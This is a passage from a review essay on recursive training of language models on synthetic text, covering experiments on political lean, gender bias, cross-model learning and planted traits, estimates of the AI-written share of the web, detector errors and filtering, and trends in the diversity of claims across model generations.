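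The experiment is weaker evidence about positions than about tone. A furious tweet and a mild one can support the same bill, so a move towards 50 could mean that the models dropped a position or that they stated it more politely. Kovač and colleagues checked their measure of text quality against human ratings, but not their measure of lean. They also generated text with a cut-off that discards any word less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, which may have removed some unusual wording. The paper's text does not give the synthetic share of the pool in the political runs, so it is hard to tell how much the human tweets limited the shift.

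The samples were also too small to track rare views. A position with a 0.1% share would have about 4 tweets in a training set of 4,000 and would appear in only 22% of samples of 250.

### The synthetic share and the source of the text

Kovač and colleagues varied the share of synthetic text in experiments on a separate collection of 2 million ordinary tweets. When one-sixteenth of the text added in each round was synthetic, quality and diversity barely changed over 20 rounds. The losses were larger at one-eighth and one-quarter, and levelled off at a share of about half. However, the researchers measured diversity by embedding distance, which can miss the loss of one side of an argument.

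Wikipedia paragraphs, by contrast, showed the largest losses at intermediate synthetic shares. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it is closer to what they already predict. If so, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of human and synthetic text would learn little from the human text and mostly from a fairly small synthetic set. The researchers reproduced the pattern in a toy simulation in which the learner favoured even numbers and the "human" data contained only odd ones. If real models learn this way, human documents influence them less than their share of the training pool suggests. Calculations that weight every document equally, including those for accumulation, would then underestimate the loss of minority views that only people write.

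The team also trained models on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, then prompted them to generate each kind of text separately. They tested whether properties of the human text in one domain, such as its quality or range of topics, predicted losses in another. Only 3 of the 21 significant predictors crossed domains. With 72 possible cross-domain effects and a 5% significance level, chance would produce three or four. The data therefore show almost no evidence that the domains influenced one another.

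This suggests that a community's text could lose variety while other text kept it, or the reverse. But the prompts named the domain, so the experiment did not test which domain's views would appear in answers to a general question.

### A balanced news collection that lost its left side

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, had earlier trained GPT-2 recursively, starting with 1,518 American news articles, 506 each from outlets rated left, centre and right. Each model wrote a new version of every article, 64 tokens at a time, and the next model trained only on those versions. They labelled the political lean of the output using a classifier trained on other articles from the same collection.

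Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's versions were 47.9% centre, 46.8% right and 5.3% left. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, although it should have brought each side closer to a third. The right-leaning share then reached 67.6% by the sixth synthetic round before levelling off. The centre share stayed at about 35% throughout the synthetic rounds, so the left must have had roughly a tenth of the output after training on human text and almost nothing at the peak.

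Left-leaning articles made up a third of the human articles, so they were far from the tail of the distribution. They were rare only in GPT-2's output. GPT-2 generated its articles deterministically, so sampling chance played no part in that step. Deterministic generation is an extreme form of sharpening, and it probably made the loss much faster than ordinary sampling would have. The labels are also less certain in later rounds, when the text became less coherent. The classifier was trained on human articles labelled by outlet, and it may have relied partly on each outlet's style.

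The paper's conclusion about retained text changed between versions. In the first, Wang and colleagues reported that both accumulation and keeping some real articles in each round effectively reduced the bias. In the revised version, keeping real articles worked when the loop began with the balanced collection but failed when it began with centre articles alone. That failure would be expected if the retained articles were also all from the centre, because they would contain no other views to restore.

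Wang and colleagues also argue that growing bias and declining text quality have different causes. They compared changes in 9,216 of GPT-2's internal units across 66 fine-tuned versions and found that bias and text quality were correlated with changes in largely different units. These are only correlations, but they fit the observation that bias sometimes grew even when the text stayed coherent.

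GPT-2 moved to the right and the newer models of Kovač and colleagues to the left, so the direction seems to depend on the base model. A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a minority position. Let *p* be the position's starting share and *b* the share the base model would give it without fine-tuning. If each round moves the share a fifth of the way towards *b*, its value after *k* rounds is

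*b* + (*p* − *b*) × 0.8^*k*

Suppose a position starts with a 0.1% share, and each round of training moves that share a fifth of the way toward a fixed level, *b*. After ten rounds, the share falls to about 0.02% if *b* is 0.01%, but rises to about 0.9% if *b* is 1%. The figure of a fifth is invented, and real models may not move at a constant rate, but the calculation shows why one of two equally rare positions could become more common while the other becomes rarer.

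### Gender gaps in biographies

Work on social groups began with simpler systems. Wang and colleagues cite research by Wyllie and colleagues (2024) on "fairness feedback loops" as evidence that classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favour certain labels over successive rounds of training.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. The model first trained on the human biographies, then trained for five rounds on its own versions of them. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so it wrote only about half of the text. In few-shot generation, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples.

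To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave each model held-out human biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and one fixed alternative. For an attorney, for example, the alternative was paralegal. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men, then took the root mean square of the differences. A higher figure means a larger gender gap. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

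The table shows the runs in which each round continued from the previous model. The last two columns come from a control that trained repeatedly on the original human biographies. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text.

| Round | Gender gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Gender gap, human text only | MMLU, human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
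| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before general damage becomes visible. Part of their evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run while the gap widened. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the drop may mean only that the text had become easier to predict. It is weak evidence of how well the model would predict human writing. MMLU scores had also fallen by more than 8 points by the time the gap in the seeded run peaked.

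In the control, after four more rounds of training on human text, MMLU had fallen almost as far as in the seeded run, but the gender gap had not grown. This suggests that repeated training on biographies caused most of the general damage in the seeded run, while the synthetic text caused the wider gap.

In the few-shot run, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but this was probably not an improvement. By the fifth round, the model's MMLU score was about 25%, the same as guessing among four options, and its accuracy on the professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model can treat two groups more equally because it is getting worse at the task for both.

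In another set of runs, each round started from an earlier model, and only the synthetic text carried over. With seeded generation, the gap rose to 17.51 in the first synthetic round, with no drop in MMLU score, and was 17.92 after the fifth. These runs are the best evidence that bias can grow without a loss of general ability. They also suggest that the first round caused most of the harm, which fits the view that models narrow their output before any recursion.

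The gaps that make up the average varied widely between professions. By the fifth round of the seeded run in the table, the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21 points at the start. The only wrong answer available was "paralegal". For nurses, the difference in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points. Attorneys, nurses and pastors together accounted for 57% of the squared gap, though the difference for pastors was already large at the start.

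Results for single professions also varied widely. In the seeded runs that restarted each round, the difference for nurses went from 27 points to 15, 8, 49 and 12. The tables give no margins of error, so small changes in the average mean little. The test also measures how a model classifies human biographies, not what it writes, so it doesn't show that male nurses or female attorneys became rarer in the synthetic text.

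Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, report that gender bias settles at a level typical of the model. They gave Gemma 2, a small Google model, 50 instructions about different occupations, had it write new instructions based on them, and repeated this for three rounds. On an embedding-based measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in a set that started low and fell in two that started higher, from 0.180 to 0.134 and from 0.273 to 0.203.

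This resembles the equilibrium in the senators' tweets, but the evidence is weak. Kattamuri and colleagues place their equilibrium between 0.11 and 0.13, and the set with the highest bias was still far above that range when the experiment stopped. A measure based on pronouns and occupations showed a different pattern, rising in the low and middle sets and barely changing in the high one. They also never retrained the model, so the experiment shows what happens when a fixed model repeatedly works from its own text. The results may differ when each model is trained on the previous model's output.

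A model can also come to serve a group less well because the group supplies less text. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues study a cycle in which a model serves some users badly and its developer then collects fewer queries from them for the next round of training.

### Models that learn from one another

A web crawl contains text from many models, so a view that one model drops might return through another. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested whether knowledge spreads between models this way. In the main experiment, two copies of a model trained on the same collection of books. One also trained on human-written science questions, and the other on human-written school mathematics problems. In every later round, each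 model trained on its original data mixed with text that both models had just written.

When half of the training text in each update was synthetic, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4 over 15 rounds, using Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0, and both models stayed about as good at their own subjects. When all the new training text was synthetic, the models still learned from each other, but the mathematics model's loss on its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

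The models' answers also became more alike. The similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on the science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on the mathematics questions. When the models were trained without synthetic text, similarity fell slightly on both.

Vu and colleagues also proved that, in linear regression, a model with too little data to estimate a quantity can under certain conditions recover it from other models' output. By analogy, a report that only one developer has could reach every model through published text. The transfer worked in the experiment partly because each model wrote in response to prompts from its own private data. Evidence for a minority view would spread this way only if someone's prompt led a model trained on that evidence to write about it.

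Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether many models preserve more knowledge than a single model does. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. After each round, they pooled the models' output and divided it among the models again. They measured perplexity on original Wikipedia text, which is a much better test than perplexity on the synthetic text.

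A single model did best only over the first few rounds. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity, and with larger models and more text the best number rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with original articles in each round mainly helped the single model, so the advantage of using several models shrank but did not disappear. Some of that advantage probably arises because each model in a large group trains on a smaller amount of degraded text, but Hodel and West judged that this could not explain the whole effect.

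They recommend policies that encourage varied models, including subsidies for systems that serve minority communities. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since its models differed through a random division of encyclopedia articles and none represented a community or a view. If the pool of one million documents were divided among 16 models, at most three would have the evidence in their training sets. Whether the others learned it would depend on what those models generated.

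Training more models per round does not always change the outcome. In a pilot experiment, Kovač and colleagues increased the number of models per round from 1 to 20 and found the same relation between the share of synthetic data and the losses in quality and diversity. However, their models all learned from the same data, while Hodel and West gave each model a separate part of the data.

### A planted opinion

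Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, came closest to following a specific opinion. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers tested seven traits, including misanthropy, a mystical tone and the belief that shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA would do badly. For each trait, they trained the first model on synthetic examples. In each later round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's output. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how strongly the answers expressed the trait, from 1 to 100.

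The planted traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which Roe and colleagues defined as a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later. In chat experiments, amplification could depend on tiny changes. A superstitious optimism grew stronger when the first model had 24 examples, but faded almost to zero with 26. When one run that showed amplification was repeated ten times with only the random choices changed, none of the repeats reproduced it. Traits were steadier with more data per round, and the mystical tone survived for at least 20 rounds in some runs, so the pull towards the base model does not always remove an opinion.

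Preference tuning gave a different result when each round continued from the previous model. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model, and traits often kept growing to an extreme. Restarting from the original model each round almost entirely prevented this. The set-up rewards movement away from the original model, so some growth is expected. It represents a developer who keeps updating one model on the ratings of users who like its latest habits, and who could therefore amplify a rare opinion as easily as a common one.

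Every document in the first training set expressed the opinion about NVIDIA, so it was not a minority view within the experiment. Roe and colleagues scored how strongly each trait appeared in answers to 12 questions, which does not show whether particular arguments survived.

| Experiment | Models, data and rounds | Measure | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovač and colleagues | Models of 1–2 billion parameters; senators' tweets; 20 rounds | Political lean | Neutral tweets replaced strongly partisan ones | 250 texts per measurement; no human check of lean scores |
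| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2; 1,518 news articles; 10 synthetic rounds | Political lean | Right-leaning share rose from 53.7% to 67.6% | Deterministic generation; less coherent text in later rounds |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B; 27,752 biographies; 5 rounds | Gender gap in recognising professions | Gap rose to 19.38, or peaked at 18.82 and fell back | No margins of error; a few professions dominate |
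| Kattamuri and colleagues | Gemma 2; 50 instructions; 3 rounds | Gender stereotypes | One measure moved towards a middle level | No retraining; measures disagree |
| Vu and colleagues | Two or three models; science, mathematics and reasoning; up to 15 rounds | Loss and similarity of answers | Models learned each other's subjects and became more alike | No opinions |
| Hodel and West | 1 to 16 small models; Wikipedia; 10 rounds | Perplexity | Several models did better over longer runs | No opinions or groups |
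| Roe and colleagues | Models of up to 70 billion parameters; seven planted traits; up to 20 rounds or more | Strength of the trait | Most traits persisted or faded | Planted trait filled the first training set |

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have taken a labelled minority position that made up a known, small share of the initial data and tracked it, along with its arguments and evidence, through rounds of recursive training. The studies of political lean come closest, but they combine many positions into one score, so their results don't show whether a particular rare view was lost.

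Such an experiment would need far more output than these teams examined. If a position starts at 0.1% and its share halves, researchers would have to examine about 50,000 texts per round to distinguish the drop clearly from chance. They would expect about 50 texts stating the position before the drop and 25 after it. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of the other texts would add about 500 false cases, so people would have to check every flagged text. A small team could check the several hundred texts flagged per round.

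Starting the position at 5% would make it much easier to count, but the result would be less informative about rare content. Evidence found in only three documents per million would be even harder to count, since 50,000 texts would contain 0.15 copies on average. Researchers could ask each model about the evidence directly, but that would test recall, not whether the evidence reaches the next round's pool.

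## How AI text enters training data and whether newer models have narrowed

Researchers chose how much synthetic text entered each round of the experiments, but developers who train on the web have to estimate it. Recent estimates of the AI-written share range from a tenth to about half. Much of the difference depends on whether researchers count newly published pages or everything online.

### New pages and the whole web

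Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to build training sets. The pages came from 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In July 2026, 10% of pages met the team's cutoff of 0.2 or higher. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 35% did.

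The 35% figure is based on fewer pages than the 10% figure. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. Both figures can hold for the English web as a whole only if fewer than a third of its pages are newer than ChatGPT. Otherwise, AI text must be more common on dated pages than on undated ones.

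Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled addresses from the Internet Archive and took the oldest stored copy of each. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published English-language websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted by a commercial version of the Pangram detector. The company Graphite counted only new articles. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), it found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and that the two had stayed roughly equal since.

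The most careful estimate for the whole web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. They also corrected for detector error. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (*f* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*)

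where *f* is the fraction of pages the detector flags, *q* is the fraction of human pages it flags by mistake, and *s* is the fraction of AI pages it catches. Visokay and colleagues estimated *q* from pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, and *s* from texts of known origin. They did this separately for different kinds of page.

| Estimate | What it counts | AI share | Detector |
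|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram, uncorrected; it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The dated pages among them that are newer than ChatGPT | 35% | The same |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites newly published in mid-2025 | 35% | Pangram v3, uncorrected |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New articles since November 2024 | About 50% | Surfer |
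| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages online in August 2026 | 24% | Open Pangram and, for English, Binoculars; corrected |

The difference between new pages and the whole web explains only part of the variation in the table. For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure from the same archive a month earlier, although both teams used Open Pangram. Correcting for detector errors accounts for little of this gap. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. With that detection rate and Pew's false-alarm rate of 1%, the correction formula raises a share of 10% only to about 13%.

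The rest of the difference may come from how the teams prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues set their own threshold, removed menus and other boilerplate, and dropped unreadable pages and those with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The dropped pages made up 42% of the archive. Short pages probably give a detector little text to flag, so keeping them would lower the percentage. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the AI share of the English web could be anything from a tenth to a third.

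Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Spennemann for a higher figure, that AI generates roughly 30% of the content on the internet. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites the same paper for 30–40% of the "active web corpus". Both figures look too high for 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, which implies about 11% at the start of that year and 19% at the end. Satharasi and Iyengar also cite a finding by the company Ahrefs that 74.2% of new pages contain AI-generated material, but a page can contain some AI text and still be mostly human-written.

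### Where the AI text is

AI text has grown fastest on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them. The lowest two tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. Most sites in these tiers belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The AI share was 27.5% in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest. It was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on American government and university sites.

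Pages with no English had a lower share, 17.0%. This is weak evidence against the prediction by Jarvis and colleagues that cheap generated text could dominate poorer language communities first, because the figure averages large languages with small ones. The correction is also much less certain than for English, since the detector caught only 36% of non-English AI text in tests that left out many languages.

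People still write most of the text on some sites where they argue with one another. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025) estimated that by October 2024, AI text made up 37% of posts on the blogging site Medium and 39% on the question site Quora, but only 2.5% on Reddit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also found little AI text on Reddit overall, with peaks of up to 9%. More recently, the company behind Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human-written but found much more AI text in long standalone posts, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

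None of these studies measured the AI share of text about disputed questions, which is the share that matters for a minority view. For a rough upper limit on the loss so far, suppose 24% of the documents in the pool of one million are synthetic and none of them states the minority position, while people state it as often as before. The position then appears in 760 documents instead of 1,000. If the AI share keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach half in a little over three years, and the position will appear in 500. This decline is slow compared with the loops that replaced the whole pool, where models that never state the position would have removed it in one round.

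The AI-written pages seem to resemble one another more than human ones. Dolezal and colleagues compared embeddings of pages within each month's sample and found an average similarity of 0.070 among AI pages and 0.053 among the others. Over the 33 months they studied, similarity also rose with the AI share. They take this as evidence that the range of ideas is shrinking, but embeddings mainly reflect topic, so the AI pages may just cover fewer subjects. The monthly correlation is also weak evidence that AI text increases similarity, because Satharasi and Iyengar found that similarity in large text collections was rising steadily before the public had chatbots. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the AI share and either factual errors or uniformity of style.

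### From the web to a training set

The share of AI text in a training set can differ from its share of the web, because a developer can combine snapshots from many years, and the older ones contain almost no AI text. If every month since January 2019 counted equally, the estimates by Visokay and colleagues would imply an AI share of about 6% or 7%. The share would be much higher in a training set made only of recent pages.

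Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, and sometimes use nothing else. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an entirely synthetic pre-training collection of questions, reasoning and answers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes synthetic text that three Qwen2.5 models wrote for a Portuguese model, to fill gaps where web text was scarce or poor. The largest produced detailed reasoning on mathematical problems, and the smallest turned low-quality web pages into structured summaries. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes similar uses for languages such as Greek, but warns that training only on synthetic text passes on errors and biases at best and erases linguistic diversity at worst.

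Developers know where this text came from, so they avoid the problem of unlabelled synthetic text. They can also prompt for a specific minority position or unusual argument. But a view missing from the prompts will appear only if the model happens to produce it. A summary of a clumsily written web page could also keep the page's conclusion while dropping the argument that made it worth reading. The Portuguese case also shows that patterns in one model family's output can enter another developer's training set without scraping.

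### What filters and detectors remove

Most developers filter web text before training on it, often by training a classifier on examples of good and bad pages and discarding whatever scores poorly. These filters do not necessarily remove synthetic text. *It's All Training* reports scores from a classifier that rates educational value from 0 to 5. On 100 documents from each collection, SYNTH averaged 2.23 and a Wikipedia-based collection averaged 1.64. Fluent, well-organised explanations score well whoever wrote them, so keeping only the best-scoring pages could raise the share of synthetic text.

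Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can help or harm a minority view. If websites have copied majority documents more often, removing the copies raises the minority's share. But if the three documents with the evidence are near copies of a single report, deduplication will leave only one. Under full replacement, the chance that the next round loses the evidence would then rise from 5% to 37%.

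AI detectors target synthetic text directly, but they also flag human writing. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on pages from before 2022 and found that it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. They estimate that 20.2% of bilingual pages contain AI text as of August 2026. If the detector caught 72.5% of those, filtering a million bilingual pages would remove about 146,000 AI pages and 227,000 human ones. Filtering a million English-only pages would remove about 238,000 AI pages and 30,000 human ones.

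Jarvis and colleagues had warned that detectors might mistake uncommon language for machine output, and these numbers show that such errors can be very unevenly distributed. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector, so the numbers aren't evidence that bilingual people write like machines. Clustering still makes it easier to lose rare evidence entirely. If the three documents that report it were on unrelated bilingual sites, the filter would remove all three only about 2% of the time, but if they shared a site, it could easily remove them all.

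A better detector would avoid most of this harm. Visokay and colleagues also ran a newer commercial version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged only two as AI-generated. But it is priced by the word, and they could not afford to run it on their whole sample, even though that sample is tiny compared with a training set.

### Filters with a narrow idea of quality

Developers can also filter synthetic text by comparing it with real examples, but this can reduce diversity even when all earlier data is kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes a mathematical model in which a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to a pool of data, generates candidates, and adds the fraction closest to a target to the pool. The pool's average moves to the target, and its variance shrinks towards zero at a rate of at most about *t*^(−ψ) after *t* rounds, where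 the constant ψ depends on how the filter selects. If ψ were 0.5, the variance could fall to about a tenth of its starting level after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000.

The original data stay in the pool, but their share keeps falling because everything added later lies near the target. A minority view could therefore lose its share even if models kept generating text that expressed it, because the filter would discard that text.

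The experiments used image generators and support the theorem only partly. Ten organisations each held a skewed selection of real images as a reference. In each round, the generator produced four times as many images as needed, and a filter chose which to add to the pool. The researchers measured recall, which is roughly the share of the variety in real images that the generated images cover. After ten rounds on a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, recall was 0.48 with random selection and between 0.35 and 0.47 with three standard filters. On two other collections, the same filters did as well as random selection or better. On photographs of faces, for example, recall was 0.46 to 0.51 with the filters and 0.28 with random selection.

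The proposed remedy, in which the ten organisations combined their references without sharing the images, worked more consistently. Recall rose to at least 0.57 on the first collection and was higher than with any standard filter on the other two. No one has shown that the same holds for text, but the obvious equivalent is to include writing by minority communities among the examples that define good text.

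### Publication that copies and publication that rewards

People and ranking systems decide what to publish and promote before a developer filters anything. In a second theorem, Riis studied how such choices affect recursive training. This theorem concerns structure rather than rare words, and it applies to *n*-gram models, which normally pick each word using only the previous *n* − 1 words. In Riis's version, the models also check whether the text could continue acceptably for another *L* words before choosing a word.

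The theorem compares two kinds of publication. Under descriptive publication, the text that models generate enters the public record, which reproduces whatever patterns are already common. Any stable state is then "shallow", meaning that the previous *n* − 1 words predict the next word as well as a longer context would. Looking ahead also gains nothing, because the structure that made it useful is gone. Under normative publication, a standard such as quality, correctness or novelty affects what enters the record. If the standard requires structure that short contexts can't produce, that structure persists.

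In a hypothetical language of five symbols, each symbol must match the one four places earlier, but the text is otherwise random. A model that uses only the previous two symbols cannot follow this rule, so its output would match by chance a fifth of the time. If that output were added to the training data unfiltered, the rule would fade. If an editor favoured text that obeyed the rule, later models could still learn it from the data, provided they could use symbols at least four places back.

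Riis measures the surviving structure by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average information that a short-context model misses per block of text. In the five-symbol example, the divergence is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per five-symbol block. For a vocabulary of *s* words, the theorem limits it to *L* log₂ *s* bits. Riis ran the two kinds of publication for 40 rounds with a vocabulary of five and *L* = 2, which gives a limit of 4.64 bits. The divergence fell almost to zero under descriptive publication and levelled off above zero under normative publication. The paper reports that level inconsistently, as 2.57 bits in one place and 0.109 in another.

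An argument with several steps has this kind of long-range structure, because its conclusion depends on premises stated much earlier. The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect that journals, editors and moderators who demand sound reasoning can keep arguments in circulation that would be lost if publication were unselective. It does not guarantee that a minority's arguments will be among them. Riis concedes that selection may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences in open-ended prose, where no proof checker or test can settle the matter. Filtering can also remove failed attempts and intermediate steps, which help people learn how to reach a result.

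The theorem does not cover current language models, which can use contexts of many thousands of words. Riis calls the *n*-gram case an idealisation, chosen because it can be solved exactly. It is still relevant to real systems because any model trained to predict the next word moves towards the patterns of the public record, whatever process shaped that record.

### Whether successive models became narrower

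If AI text on the web were already narrowing models substantially, newer models should produce a smaller range of claims than older ones. Wright and colleagues tested this on 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The models included several generations each of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-5.

The study covered 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 were historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Each model responded to 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay, first without and then with extracts from web pages. This produced 1.7 million responses containing 70 million separate claims. Each topic's score is the Hill–Shannon diversity of its claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse.

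Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains over the previous generation. This is the best direct evidence against the idea that models were already collapsing by 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with confident forecasts of steady decline.

All the models produced less diverse claims than a web search. Wright and colleagues extracted claims from up to 40 top Google results per topic, using only the topic's name as the query. The pages scored 3,110 on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. They consider the search score a lower limit because of how they adjusted the samples for comparison. The gap was much larger for an average model working from memory, which scored about 940 by their statistical estimate. Access to web extracts added about 657, though this benefit could shrink if models wrote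 the pages.

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 points higher for diversity and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. The gap could also arise because small models make more mistakes. The score does not depend on whether claims are true, so a model that invented a different date each time would score higher than one that always gave the correct date.

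The same problem affects the comparison over time. Newer models may give more detailed answers, and each extra detail counts as a claim even if every answer takes the same side. Shrinking the samples to equal coverage cannot distinguish a wider range of views from a larger number of facts. For example, a model could score higher on the history of a war while giving only one account of who was to blame.

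The rise also provides little evidence about rare content. Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which they acknowledge excludes niche subjects. Human text on the chosen topics is plentiful, and all the events took place before the earliest model's training data ended. Evidence reported in only three documents could have disappeared from every model without affecting the trend. The results by country suggest where such losses might occur. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with English and local-language Wikipedia articles for eight countries. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five countries, and they did not match the local ones significantly more for any country.

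The newest models in the comparison came out in 2025 and must have trained largely on older text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text made up about 11% to 19% of web pages that year. If a minority position appeared in 0.1% of human-written text and in no AI text, its share of a training set with 11% AI text would still be 0.089%. A change that small would not be detectable in a trend in overall diversity. The AI share has grown fastest since January 2025, mostly too late to affect these models.

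Between model generations, developers also used more data, filtered it differently, added synthetic text of their own and revised their tuning methods. Any of these changes could have increased diversity by more than AI text from the web reduced it. Successive releases therefore differ from rounds of the experimental loop, in which only the training text changes. A fairer test would be to train identical models on Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 and 2026, or on one recent snapshot with and without its AI-generated pages, and then ask them questions on which a few human documents disagree with the rest.

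## Loops that run through readers and search tools

Fresh human text keeps a minority position's share of the pool above a floor, but only if people keep stating the position as often as before. Readers who get their answers from a chatbot may write less, or may repeat what the chatbot told them. A search tool may also stop showing them pages that state the position. With 10% fresh human text in each pool, the floor in the example was 0.01%. If people wrote half as much, and the share of their writing that stated the position also halved, the floor would drop to 0.0025%.

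### When people write less

Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell when ChatGPT came out. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar platforms that ChatGPT should not have affected, and concluded that ChatGPT caused the decline. The decline may overstate the risk to writing that defends minority positions, because people who write in defense of such positions usually want to persuade others, whereas someone who needs to fix a program can get what they want from a chatbot.

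Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give an economic reason to expect a wider decline. In their model, a person who studies a problem learns about their own situation and adds a little to shared knowledge. Personalised AI advice makes studying less worthwhile, and people ignore what others lose when they stop. If the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly enough to it, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero. Better ways of pooling human knowledge make this outcome less likely.

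*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the second objection with a version in which AI generates data. Their results carry over if those data are an imperfect substitute for human learning, except that some shared knowledge always remains. The model is less useful for studying minority views because its shared knowledge is an estimate of something everyone wants to know. It can represent a fall in total contributions, but not the loss of one side of a dispute.

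Another critic, Robbins, points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model has the same preferences and that its generations never overlap. The model therefore contains nobody who cares more than others about rare knowledge, and no older people who could pass it on.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

An earlier model, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), does include rare knowledge. It represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve with fairly heavy tails. At each step, 25 people each decide whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from its centre, or do neither. By default, the AI samples only within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve.

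Public knowledge is a second curve, estimated from the 100 most recent samples. A person's reward depends on how far their sample moves this public curve towards the true one. Peterson measures the gap between the curves with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap.

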